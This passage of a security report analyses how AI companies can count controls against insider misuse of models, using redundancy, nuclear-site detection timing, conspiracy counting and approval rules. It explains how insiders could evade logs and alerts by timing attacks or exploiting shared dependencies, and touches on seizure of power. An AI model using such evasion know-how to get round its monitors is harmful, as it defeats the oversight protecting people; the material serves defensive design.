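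The count also treats all unknown flaws as equally hard to obtain, and assumes that an attacker is much less likely to have several at once than to have one. Wang and colleagues reason that each flaw is useful only until somebody discloses and fixes it. But they mention Stuxnet, a computer worm that used four unknown flaws. The assumption is weaker still at an AI company whose staff can use a model that finds such flaws, as Anthropic's staff could with Claude Mythos Preview.

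This method can represent insiders only by giving the attacker some access at the start. If the analyst assumes an insider on every computer, no network is safe against even one flaw, which Wang and colleagues call a trivial result. An AI company can avoid this by analyzing one role at a time and giving the attacker only that role's access at the start.

Finally, someone has to decide which flaws are distinct. The examples assume that different programs have different flaws, but programmers who work separately can make the same mistake.

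### Programs written separately

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes the majority answer each time it runs. If the programs fail independently, two will rarely be wrong at once. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

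Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

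Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also gives a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and some programs that failed together were written by students at different universities.

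Using several programs still reduced failures. A later article, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, reports that a single program failed in about 700 cases per million on average, while a group of three that voted failed in about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the voting groups would have failed in about one case per million.

Knight and Leveson were replying to Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the technique, and his former students. These critics argued that the programming had been casual, the problem small and the testing inadequate, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own studies, where failure rates were available. The critics' main counterexample counted faults but did not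 test whether failures were independent. Its specification also prescribed the algorithms, so the programs had less room to differ. A NASA study of 20 programs, with one of the critics among its authors, used a method close to the one the critics recommended and also found that failures were not independent.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for the problem they studied, not that separate programs were useless. Their critics never showed that better methods restore independence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need.

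The question matters again because AI has made programs easy to write. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting with many programs written to one specification. A company might ask AI to write two filters separately and count them as two controls. The 1986 experiment doesn't show how AI-written programs fail, but students who had never met made the same mistakes in it, so it would be unwise to assume that two filters from the same AI model miss different requests.

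### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers have a simple way to include shared failures in their calculations. The beta-factor model divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that disable all similar components at once. If each component fails with probability *p*, and β is the shared fraction of its failures, the probability that all *n* components fail is approximately

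*P*(*n*) = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ.

Suppose each control fails 1% of the time and 10% of its failures are shared. For two controls, this gives 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108. If the failures were independent, it would be 0.01² = 0.0001, less than a tenth as much. A third control barely helps:

| Number of controls | Independent failures | 10% shared | 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
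| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 | 0.00059 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 | 0.00050 |

Halving the shared fraction reduces the risk far more than adding the third control. In the NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) reports that shared causes typically account for about a tenth of failures, and that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little. Jones recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, separating the units physically, and avoiding shared control or power.

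The model is crude because it assumes that a shared failure disables every control, which leaves out a setting that disables only two of three. It also applies only to controls that an insider must defeat together. When the insider has alternative routes, a shared step can lower the overall chance of success instead of raising it. Suppose two routes begin with the same step, which succeeds 10% of the time, and then each needs a different step that succeeds half the time. Each route succeeds 5% of the time, and treating them as independent would give a 9.75% chance that at least one works. The correct figure is 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5%, because both routes fail if the shared step fails. Homer, Ou and Schmidt show how to correct for this on larger maps in *A Sound and Practical Approach to Quantifying Security Risk in Enterprise Networks*.

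These probabilities describe accidents better than they describe a deliberate insider. A failure rate of 1% is an average over ordinary days, but the insider can choose the day. Suppose two controls are both down on 0.108% of days, and each day is independent of the last. The chance of at least one such day in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.00108)³⁶⁵ ≈ 33%.

An insider who can see when both controls are down can wait until they are. Other insiders may look for the shared weakness and try to cause the failure themselves. Their chance of success depends on who can reach the login system or the configuration, which is hard to judge from past accidents. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) draws a similar distinction between protecting a site from random hazards and protecting it from intelligent people, who may think of an attack that the site's designers didn't.

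### When more guards make a site less secure

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure, in three ways:

- One of the new guards may be working for the attackers and may be able to defeat all the others.
- Guards may make less effort because they expect their colleagues to act. Sagan calls this social shirking.
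- The organisation may feel safer and take more risks, which he calls overcompensation.

The risk of having a disloyal guard grows quickly with the number of guards. If each guard has a 1% chance of being disloyal, a force of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one. Guards are also well placed to do harm. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes how Sikh bodyguards stayed in the security unit of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, after she ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in 1984. Two of them then killed her.

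A new monitoring system at an AI company needs people to run it. If those people can also change the filters or read the model's weights, the company has added a control on everyone else but has also created an insider role with a short route to unrestricted use.

Bunn agrees that guards affect one another, but replies that the size of the effect is unknown. Sagan illustrated shirking with a single guard who is 75% effective and assumed that every extra guard makes each member of the force 15 percentage points less effective. Bunn tried multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption:

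| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Six guards are useless under Sagan's assumption but better than one guard under the other two assumptions. No public data show which assumption is closest to reality. Bunn proposes finding out from exercises in which mock attackers test nuclear sites.

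Larger forces also have advantages that Sagan's calculation leaves out. Guards who think they can win are more likely to stay and fight. One traitor among five guards may decide a battle against three attackers, but one among 20 probably won't. A larger force can require two people at every critical post, so that a single insider can't act alone. For an AI company, this last advantage depends on how it uses its extra staff. Ten administrators who can each switch off the log are more dangerous than two, but if every change needs two administrators to agree, none of them can switch it off alone.

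*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer. In the simulation, disloyal guards make security fall as the guard force grows, and shirking makes this worse. Overcompensation doesn't reduce security by itself, but it leaves the system more vulnerable to disloyal guards. The simulation uses Sagan's hypotheses and invented numbers, so it shows what would follow if he were right about how guards behave, which remains uncertain.

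Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009) defend redundancy more generally in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*. They calculate that its value depends on how common shared failures are, how many units there already are and what another one costs. They think engineers should find and reduce the shared causes instead of criticising redundancy itself. The beta-factor figures support this view, because a second control still reduces the chance of complete failure by almost 90% when 10% of failures are shared. A company with one control on a route should usually add another, but if it already has three, it will probably gain more by making them more independent of each other.

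### Checking controls in pairs

A company can test whether its controls are independent without estimating probabilities, by asking who or what could disable both controls in each pair on a route. A route with four controls has six pairs and one with ten has 45, so a small team can check most routes by hand.

In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) distinguishes failures that cause one another from failures with a common outside cause, and it helps to look for each separately. For example, if a company's alert system relies on a log, switching off the log also silences the alerts, even if different teams run the two on different computers. An outside cause might be an administrator with power over both, a shared supplier, or a manager who can give orders to both teams. For approvals, the cause might be that two approvers trust each other and don't look closely at what the other has signed.

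The people who run a control may not know everything it depends on. The company can check their account of its dependencies in a test copy of its systems by switching off each shared service in turn and recording which controls stop working.

For the four checkpoints at the start of this section, the test would find the login system in all six pairs. It would also find the serving configuration in the filter and log pair. Without the test, the company would discover this second weakness only after fixing the login system.

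If no two controls on a route share a dependency, each control has to fail separately, and the company can count them all. If some pairs share a dependency, comparing pairs isn't enough to give the count. Suppose a route has three controls and every pair shares a dependency. If all three rely on the same login system, the insider needs to defeat only that system. If one pair shares an administrator, another a supplier and the third a configuration setting, no single failure disables all three controls, and the insider needs to defeat two things. The analyst still has to find the smallest set of failures that disables every control on the route, but comparing pairs identifies which shared dependencies to include.

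## When a control that only detects should count

A control that detects a step without blocking it should count only if somebody responds in time to stop the attack. Engineers who protect nuclear sites call this rule timely detection. For them, an alarm protects a target only if guards can arrive before the intruder completes the remaining steps.

Sandia's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a training course from an American national laboratory, explains why two simpler measures of security don't work. The first is the total time an intruder needs to get past the locks and walls on a route, but if nobody knows the intruder is there, the delay only slows the theft. The second is the chance of detecting the intruder anywhere on the route, which includes alarms that go off too late to stop the theft.

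### Adversary sequence diagrams

To compare the routes into a site, analysts draw an adversary sequence diagram. It resembles a privilege graph with areas as the points, and doors, gates and walls as the arrows. Sandia gives five steps:

1. Divide the site into areas, from outside the fence to the target.
2. List every way through each boundary between two areas.
3. Mark the targets.
4. Merge ways through that have identical protection, and drop boundaries that protect very little.
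5. Label what remains and connect each way through to the areas on either side.

The analyst then assigns a chance of detection and a delay to each way through a boundary. Sandia's sample site has five boundaries around its vault, with 2, 3, 3, 2 and 2 ways through them, so there are 72 routes in. Merging two identical doors reduces this to 48. A thief also has to get out, so there are 48² = 2,304 combinations of routes in and out. The analyst judges the site by the route on which guards are least likely to interrupt the intruder, as a control count uses the route with the fewest controls.

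### The last useful alarm

In one of Sandia's examples, a saboteur wants to destroy a pump and the guards need 120 seconds to arrive. Each alarm goes off when the saboteur finishes the step it covers.

| Step | Time it takes | Chance of detection | Time left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get through the fence | 6 s | 0.1 | 308 s |
| Get through the outer door | 84 s | 0.6 | 224 s |
| Get through the wall | 120 s | 0.7 | 104 s |
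| Get through the inner door | 84 s | 0.9 | 20 s |
| Destroy the pump | 20 s | 1.0 | 0 s |

After the outer door the saboteur still needs 224 seconds, so the guards can get there. After the wall only 104 seconds remain and they can't. The outer door is the critical detection point, the last place where detection still helps. Only the alarms up to that point count, and the chance that at least one of them works is

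1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.64.

The chance of detecting the saboteur before they reach the pump is much higher, at 0.99, but over a third of the time the guards would arrive too late. Better sensors on the wall or the inner door wouldn't change the 0.64.

Sandia suggests three improvements, which together raise the figure to 0.997. Any one of them would achieve most of the increase. Raising the chance of detection at the outer door to 0.9 gives 0.91. Making the pump take 30 seconds longer to destroy gives 0.89, because the saboteur then needs 134 seconds after the wall, long enough for the wall's alarm to count. Cutting the guards' response to 40 seconds also gives 0.89, because the wall's alarm then counts too.

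### The EASI calculation

This cut-off is too sharp, since guards are sometimes early and intruders sometimes slow. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, introduced a calculation that allows for such variation and was simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. EASI stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. For each sensor *i* on a route, the analyst works out three things:

1. The chance of an alarm, *A*ᵢ. This is the chance that the sensor detects the intruder multiplied by the chance that the message reaches the guards.
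2. The chance that the guards then arrive in time, *R*ᵢ. This depends on the average time the intruder still needs, the guards' average response time, and how much both vary. EASI assumes that the times follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
3. The chance that no earlier sensor has already raised the alarm.

Multiplying the three gives the sensor's contribution, and adding up the contributions gives the probability of interruption:

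*P*(*I*) = *A*₁*R*₁ + (1 − *A*₁)*A*₂*R*₂ + (1 − *A*₁)(1 − *A*₂)*A*₃*R*₃ + …

*EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) works through an example of a break-in with three sensors. The guards take four minutes on average to respond, and 90% of messages reach them.

| Sensor | Chance of alarm | Time left | Chance guards arrive in time | Chance of no earlier alarm | Contribution |
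|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera outside | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 7.6 min | about 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Outer door | 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.87 | 3.6 min | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Inner door | 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.87 | 0.1 min | about 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

The total is 0.35, although two of the sensors are almost perfect. A much better camera, with a 0.8 chance of detection, would raise it to 0.75. Halving the guards' response time would raise it to 0.91, because the outer door's alarm would then come early enough for them to respond.

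The sharp cut-off would have given 0.27 here, which is too low, but it can also give a figure that is too high. In an exercise from Sandia's *Path Analysis* (2011), the intruder needs another 164 seconds after the last useful alarm, and the guards take 146 seconds on average, give or take 44. The cut-off gives about 0.8, but EASI gives 0.54, because the guards can easily take 18 seconds longer than average. An AI company's alert has the same weakness if it is usually only just fast enough.

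EASI also assumes that the guards are strong enough once they arrive. In its course, Sandia treats this as a separate probability and multiplies it by EASI's, though it calls that method discredited and says analysts now simulate whole attacks. At an AI company, stopping the job depends on whether the person who receives the alert can and will do it. An on-call engineer might readily halt a contractor's job but hesitate to halt the chief executive's.

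### Insiders

The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) lists access, authority and knowledge as advantages that insiders may have over outsiders. Each affects a different part of the calculation.

A locked door doesn't slow down someone with a key, and the IAEA warns that delays may not work against someone who can get into a computer system with existing credentials. It recommends that protection for such systems emphasise prevention and, even more, detection and response. But with little to slow the person down, the response has to be very fast.

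*Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design* (Ozkutuk and Chirayath, 2023) simulated an outsider with an insider's help at an imaginary nuclear institute. On the weakest route, the probability of interruption was 0.83 without an insider. It fell to 0.81 if the insider removed detection at a point on that route, 0.77 if they removed delay, and 0.73 if they removed both. The drops are small because the outsider still had to break through everything else, whereas an insider acting alone may face hardly any of it.

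An insider may have authority over the alarm. The IAEA notes that insiders may disable or ignore alarms, and wants sites to plan their response assuming that one of the responders could be the adversary. So an alert shouldn't count as a control against the person who receives it or anyone who can order that person to ignore it.

Knowledge lets insiders choose their moment and spread the act over months. They may take one step and wait to see whether anyone notices. The IAEA says that the idea of a path or timeline may then not apply, which removes the basis of EASI. It also points out a disadvantage for the insider, which is that repeating an action gives others more chances to notice it. If each of 20 short sessions with a model has an independent 5% chance of attracting attention, the chance that at least one does is

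1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

That holds only if each session could attract attention. If the reviewer looks only at long sessions, twenty short ones may all go unreviewed. The IAEA therefore wants investigators to examine minor signals together.

Sandia's course shows how much these advantages vary between roles. For an example of sabotage from a reactor's control room, it gives illustrative chances of detecting each kind of insider at three stages. The last column, which is not in the course, leaves out the sabotage stage, on the assumption that an alarm there would come too late.

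| Role | Entering the site | Entering the control room | During the sabotage | At any stage | Before the sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| Guard | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Manager | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Technician | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Operator | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 |

The guard and the manager look equally easy to detect if timing is ignored. Sandia often assumes that guards will catch an insider they have detected stealing material, because the insider still has to leave the site. It accepts that guards may not arrive in time to stop sabotage. Misuse of a model is closer to sabotage, because the insider can do it all from a desk.

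### A misuse that takes ten hours

Suppose an insider starts a job on an unrestricted model that will give them what they want after ten hours. A detecting control can stop them if

time to notice + time to decide + time to halt the job < 10 hours.

One company reads its log every Monday morning and needs two hours to investigate a suspicious entry and halt the job. To stop the job in time, it has to read the log within the job's first eight hours. If the insider starts at a random time, the chance of this is 8/168, or about 5%. An insider who knows the schedule can reduce the chance to zero by starting just after a reading. Reading the log daily raises the chance to a third for a random start, but an insider can still avoid detection in time by starting just after a reading. The log should not add to the control count for this misuse under either schedule.

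Another company has an alert that goes off within an hour and reaches an engineer who can halt the job. If the engineer needs an hour to check the alert, they stop the insider with eight hours left. This alert should count as a control on any role that can't silence it or overrule the engineer.

An alert should also work at the worst time of the week, because the insider may choose when to start. Sandia advises using a response time that guards can reliably meet, which will normally be longer than their average. If nobody answers Sunday night's alerts until Monday morning, twelve hours later, the company shouldn't count the alert. OpenAI says it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but that doesn't shorten the wait for somebody or something to give the order.

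The ten hours should end when the insider has what they need, which may be well before the job finishes. If the first useful answer comes after ten minutes, an engineer who needs an hour to halt the job is too slow, and only an automatic halt would help. For theft of the weights, the time ends when the copy leaves the company's computers, since the company can't halt a job on somebody else's.

A slow control may still detect a slower plan in time. If an insider needs 20 sessions over ten weeks, the Monday reading happens about ten times before they finish. The IAEA applies the same reasoning to someone who steals nuclear material a little at a time. The site has to detect the thefts before the thief has collected enough. A company should therefore decide separately for each kind of misuse whether a log counts.

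Detection is also rarely certain, but a count can only go up by whole numbers. One solution is to set a minimum probability of interruption, as Sandia does for nuclear sites, and count detecting controls only if they reach it. If the minimum were 90%, an alert with a 70% chance of working in time would add nothing by itself. Two such alerts that fail independently would reach 91% together and count as one control.

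### Deterrence by later exposure

A log that is read too late to stop a misuse may still deter it. The IAEA says that the prospect of discipline or prosecution might deter insiders, and that records of who went where can help investigators find suspects. It expects a non-violent insider to risk being detected but probably not being identified. To deter such a person, a log has to show who did something as well as what they did, so a log of an account that twelve people share will deter them much less.

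A company should not count deterrence as a control. Sandia's course says that nobody can quantify its effect, and it works only on people who fear the consequences. The IAEA's list of motives includes ideology, revenge and coercion, and an insider with one of these motives may accept punishment or fear something else more than punishment. Next to the count, the company can record whether each route would leave evidence, who would see that evidence and whether it would identify the insider.

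Later exposure is weakest against a seizure of power. With ordinary misuse, the company can punish an insider who succeeded. If *p* is the chance that it identifies and punishes them, and *L* is what they would lose, their expected loss is *pL*. After a successful seizure of power, nobody may be left to punish it. The insider then has to fear punishment only if the attempt fails, so the expected loss is

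(1 − *s*) × *pL*,

where *s* is the chance of success. With *p* = 0.9, this is 0.81*L* for an attempt with a 10% chance of success, but only 0.18*L* for one with an 80% chance. Even a perfect log would raise the second figure only to 0.2*L*. Deterrence therefore fails where it matters most, against people who have good reason to expect to win.

A log has to help stop such people during their preparations. If those take six months, reading the log weekly might be soon enough. But the readers must be able to recognise the preparations, and they need a way to act that the leader of the attempt can't block. A security team that reports only to the chief executive has no such way to act if the chief executive is the one preparing to seize power.

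## Counting people: approvals, separation of duties and collusion

An attack can require more or fewer people than there are controls. One skilled engineer might defeat three automatic checks alone, while a single rule requiring three colleagues' signatures means that four people have to take part, counting the insider. The number of people matters because any colleague the insider asks for help may refuse and report the request, whereas a filter can only block it.

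### Finding the fewest people

A computer can find the smallest group able to reach an unrestricted model by testing groups on the privilege graph:

1. Pool everything that the members of the group can access or approve.
2. Follow the arrows from that pool and add whatever the group can now obtain, including anything that requires two things at once. Repeat until nothing new turns up.
3. Check whether the pool includes unrestricted use.

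The analyst tests each person alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and stops at the first group that succeeds. To get the figure for one role, the analyst tests only groups that include someone in that role. The test assumes that the group can defeat any automatic check, because the control count already covers those checks. Before testing, the analyst has to merge accounts that belong to the same person, so that no one is counted twice.

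A company of 200 people has 19,900 possible pairs and about 1.3 million possible groups of three, which a computer can test easily. Larger groups soon become too numerous to test, but a company mainly needs to know whether one or two people are enough to get past the controls.

### Conspirators in the take-grant model

Snyder found a faster method for the take-grant model, in which people spread rights by taking them from others or granting them. A conspirator here is anyone who must apply at least one of the model's rules. The method first finds each person's reach, which is the person plus everything they can take rights from or grant rights to, directly or through a chain of take rights. It then draws a line between two people if one can pass a right to the other without anyone else's help, either because one can reach the other directly or because one can grant rights to something the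 other can take them from.

The lines form a graph that contains only people. The smallest number of conspirators is the number of people on the shortest chain that starts with someone who has the right or can take it from whoever does, and ends with the person who wants it or someone who can grant it to them.

UC Davis' *Lecture 3, April 3* (2026) contains a worked example, retold here with names instead of letters. Elena can read a file that Xavier wants. She can grant rights to Dan. Carl can take rights from Dan and grant rights to Bea. Bea can grant rights to a shared account, and Xavier can take them from it. The shortest chain is Elena, Carl, Bea and Xavier, so there are four conspirators, and they need five steps:

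1. Elena grants Dan the right to read the file.
2. Carl takes that right from Dan.
3. Carl grants it to Bea.
4. Bea grants it to the shared account.
5. Xavier takes it from the shared account.

Dan has the right for a while but never acts, so he doesn't count as a conspirator. He may not even know he has it. If Elena, like Carl, could only take rights from Dan, neither of them could leave a right with him for the other to collect. Dan would then have to act, and there would be five conspirators.

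Snyder's method has to compare every pair of people. For a company of 5,000, that is about 12.5 million comparisons, which is still a small job for a computer.

The result is the number of people who must act, and some of them may be careless or deceived rather than disloyal. Bea, for example, might grant rights to the shared account every week as part of her job. To find how many people would have to be dishonest, a company should go through the chain and ask what each person would have to know.

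The smallest conspiracy may also not be the most likely. *Extending The Take-Grant Protection System* (Frank and Bishop, 1996) describes two software pirates who could exchange messages by a short route through the Software Publishers' Association but would choose a longer one that avoids it. The paper therefore gives each step a weight and looks for the route with the lowest total. If the steps are independent, an ordinary shortest-route method can also find the most probable route, by giving a step that succeeds with probability *p* a length of −log(*p*), although Frank and Bishop considered using probabilities and thought this would be too hard. Suppose an insider could go through two friends who would each agree half the time, or through a head of security who would agree 1% of the time. If the friends decide independently, the route through them succeeds 25% of the time, even though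 it needs more people.

### Passing on information instead of access

People can also share what they know without sharing their access. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* gives the example of Cathy, who has no right to read a document but can see it over Alice's shoulder. The paper adds rules for such cases, such as one that lets information pass between two people if one can write to a mailbox and the other can read it.

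The count then works much as before, except that a person's reach also includes what they can read and write. In one of Bishop's examples, an insider wants the contents of a file. One accomplice takes the right to read the file from somebody who has it. A second grants the insider the right to read a mailbox, and the first then copies the file into that mailbox. Three people are enough, including the insider. The accomplices share only the mailbox and can't pass permissions through it, so no number of people in this example could give the insider the right to read the file itself.

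Bishop shows that stealing information never takes more conspirators than stealing the right to access it, and sometimes takes fewer. The count for information is often the relevant one for an AI company, because a model's answers are information. Even if a safety researcher can't share access to a helpful-only model, they could still run a colleague's requests and paste the answers into a document. The colleague then needs only one accomplice, however many approvals guard the access itself. The weights are much harder to steal this way, because the insider needs the actual file.

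The same methods can help after a theft. *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1996) applies them to a network to narrow down who could have taken part. Snyder points out that conspirators may delete rights afterwards to hide what they did. So to investigate this way, a company needs a record of past permissions as well as current ones, kept where the suspects can't change it.

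### Requiring at least *k* people

A company can also decide how many people an action should require, then arrange its permissions to match. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri trace this idea in computer security to the 1975 work of Saltzer and Schroeder, who credited Roger Needham with the observation that if a lock needs two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

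Li and colleagues give the requirement an exact form. Suppose a sensitive task needs the permissions *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ. The task requires at least *k* people if

no group of *k* − 1 people has all of *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ between them.

Their example, from Clark and Wilson, is buying goods, which involves ordering them, recording the invoice, checking that the goods have arrived and authorising payment. The company wants at least three people involved, and wants no one to both order goods and authorise payment. Suppose Alice can check goods and authorise payment, while Bob can order goods and record invoices. The second rule holds because neither can both order and authorise payment, but the first fails because the two of them can complete a purchase without a third person.

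A computer can test the requirement for *k* = 2 by checking each person's permissions separately. For larger *k* it has to check groups of people. Li and colleagues prove that the general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But the time grows quickly only with *k*, and few companies would require more than three or four people.

Li and colleagues assume that having one permission never leads to another. At an AI company this is often false, because an administrator may be able to grant themselves permissions they lack. The test is therefore reliable only if the analyst first uses the privilege graph to work out every permission each group could obtain.

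### Why mutually exclusive roles can fail

Most companies give permissions to roles and then assign people to roles. They usually try to separate duties by declaring certain roles mutually exclusive, so nobody may hold more than one of them. In the buying example, Li and colleagues forbid anyone to hold more than one of the warehouse, accounting and finance roles. They also forbid anyone in finance to hold the engineering or quality control role, the two roles that can order goods. These rules are enough to guarantee both of the company's requirements.

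Rules like these are popular partly because they are easy to check. A computer can look at one person's roles at a time without considering groups. But a company can follow every such rule and still let one person complete the task, in several ways:

- One role may contain every permission the task needs. If a release manager at an AI company can change both the filters and the logs, it makes no difference that the filter engineer and the logging engineer must be different people.
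- Someone may add a permission to a role later. The list of exclusive roles stays the same but no longer separates the duties.
- The system may forbid only using both roles in the same session. A person can then log in with one role, do half of the task, log out and do the rest with the other.
- A person may change jobs. Li and colleagues describe Bob, who orders some goods, loses his permission to order and gains permission to authorise payments. He can now pay for his own order, although he never had both permissions at once.

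The company can prevent the last problem by recording who did each step of a task and not letting the same person do another step of it. It could also cancel Bob's unfinished orders when he changes jobs. An AI company could likewise cancel a person's open access requests before making them an approver.

Li and colleagues also prove that checking whether a set of exclusive roles achieves its purpose is coNP-complete, even in the simplest case, where the rules cover only pairs of roles and the aim is to stop one person from acting alone. They warn that people often call the rules "separation of duty" and so lose sight of what the rules are for. A company should first write down the aim, such as "no one person can switch off both the filter and the log", and test the actual permissions against it whenever those permissions change.

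### Trust in a rural bank

Separation of duties works only if the second person is a real obstacle. Ortalo and Deswarte tried to measure this obstacle at a small Crédit Agricole branch in Villefranche-de-Rouergue, France, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Information System Security Experimented in a Bank Organization*. They read the bank's internal documents, spent several days at the branch and drew a privilege graph of 35 staff. An arrow from employee A to employee B meant that B trusted A enough for A to obtain B's privileges.

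Ortalo and Deswarte gave abuse of a colleague's trust a success rate of 1 and abuse of a customer's trust a rate of ½, because several executives told them in an interview that the second was twice as hard. One unit of effort is therefore the average needed to exploit one particular colleague.

They first asked how easily each employee could get a loan of $100,000 or more approved without the authority to approve it. Only six people could grant such loans, so the other 29 were possible attackers. The table shows some of them, with the mean effort to failure (METF) for each.

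| Employees | Number of routes | Colleagues to exploit on the shortest route | METF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A22, A33 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| A15 | 65 | 1 | 0.277 |
| A10 | 671 | 1 | 0.285 |
| A4, A17, A25 | 65 | 2 | 1.277 |
| A19 | 1 | 2 | 2.000 |
| A18, A32, A35 | 0 | – | – |

A4 needs more effort than A22, even though A4 has 65 routes and A22 has only one. The figures for A4 are what one would expect if A15 were the only colleague who trusted A4. A4 would first have to exploit A15, which takes one unit of effort, and could then use A15's 65 routes, which take another 0.277. The number of routes would do little to reduce A4's total effort because they would all start with exploiting A15.

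The number of people an attack requires can also be a misleading measure of risk. A10, A15 and A22 each need to exploit one colleague, but A10 and A15 need less than a third of A22's effort because they have more colleagues to try. Two engineers at an AI company may each need one accomplice to reach the weights, but if half the infrastructure team trusts one of them, that engineer is the greater risk.

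### How many people should be able to approve

The second question was about bearer bonds, which belong to whoever has them and are therefore difficult to audit. An employee could cheat a customer who trusted them, at an average effort of 1/(½) = 2. Ortalo and Deswarte considered requiring a second employee to approve each transaction. If *n* colleagues are able to approve, the dishonest employee can try any of them, so the success rates add up to *na*, where *a* is the rate for one colleague. With *c* as the rate for a customer,

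METF = 1/(*na*) + 1/*c*.

If the bank requires one approval when it issues the bonds and another when it converts them to cash, the first term doubles to 2/(*na*). With *a* = 1 and *c* = ½, the results are:

| Colleagues able to approve | METF with one approval | METF with two approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| 6 | 2.17 | 2.33 |

An approval that only one colleague can give raises the effort from 2 to 3. If any of six colleagues can give it, the effort rises only to 2.17. Two approvals that six people can each give add less effort than one approval that only one person can give. In every row with a single approval, the fraud takes one insider and one colleague, so a count of people would not show the difference. Ortalo and Deswarte recommend that only one or two employees should be able to approve.

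It is usually better to have two approvers than one. With only one, nobody can check that person's own requests, and work stops when they are ill. Two approvers can check each other, though each needs to persuade only the other to collude.

The formula assumes that the insider can keep trying colleagues until one gives in, and that nobody who refuses tells anyone. Suppose instead that each approver has an independent 5% chance of being willing to help, and that anyone unwilling reports the request. An insider who doesn't know which approvers would help gets one try and succeeds 5% of the time, however many approvers there are. If the insider does know in advance, the probability of success rises to 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 26% for six approvers. Sagan's worry about disloyal guards rests on the same calculation. Extra approvers are therefore most dangerous in a close team, where people know who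 signs without reading.

The study covers one branch and two kinds of abuse, and it gives every colleague the same success rate, although some are surely more careful than others. The rates come from executives' opinions, and Ortalo and Deswarte didn't compare the results with any actual fraud. They describe the practical information from the example as limited and say they aimed to show that the method could work in a real organisation. They also accept that a bank can't regulate who trusts whom, so they propose changing the approval procedure instead. The exact figures shouldn't carry over to an AI company, but extra approvers weaken an approval for the same reason anywhere the person asking can choose whom to ask.

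### Whether an AI reviewer counts as a second person

In 2025, GitHub's *Using Copilot code review* stated that its AI reviewer, Copilot, only commented on pull requests (proposed changes to code). Its reviews didn't count towards the approvals that many companies require. This changed on 1 September 2026, and Copilot can now submit approvals that count (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in preview and off by default. Enterprise administrators can block it everywhere or let each organisation decide. An organisation can turn it on for all or some of its repositories, or leave the choice to repository administrators, who can also choose which files Copilot may approve. If someone changes the code after Copilot approves it, the approval lapses, as a person's would.

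If a company requires one approval and lets Copilot give it, the minimum number of people needed to change the code falls from two to one. The change still has to pass a review, so the company may count the review as one control, but it should not count Copilot as a person.

An AI reviewer could be a better control than a busy colleague, because it reads every line and isn't influenced by friendship with the team or fear of the chief executive. GitHub's announcement gives no figures on how often Copilot approves a harmful change, so it doesn't settle the question. But even a very strict AI reviewer can't strengthen the process if its approval is only an alternative to a human's. In the bank's formula, if the insider succeeds with the AI reviewer at a rate of *r*, the first term falls from 1/(*na*) to 1/(*na* + *r*). If the company instead requires the AI's approval as well as a colleague's,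 the formula gains a term of 1/*r*.

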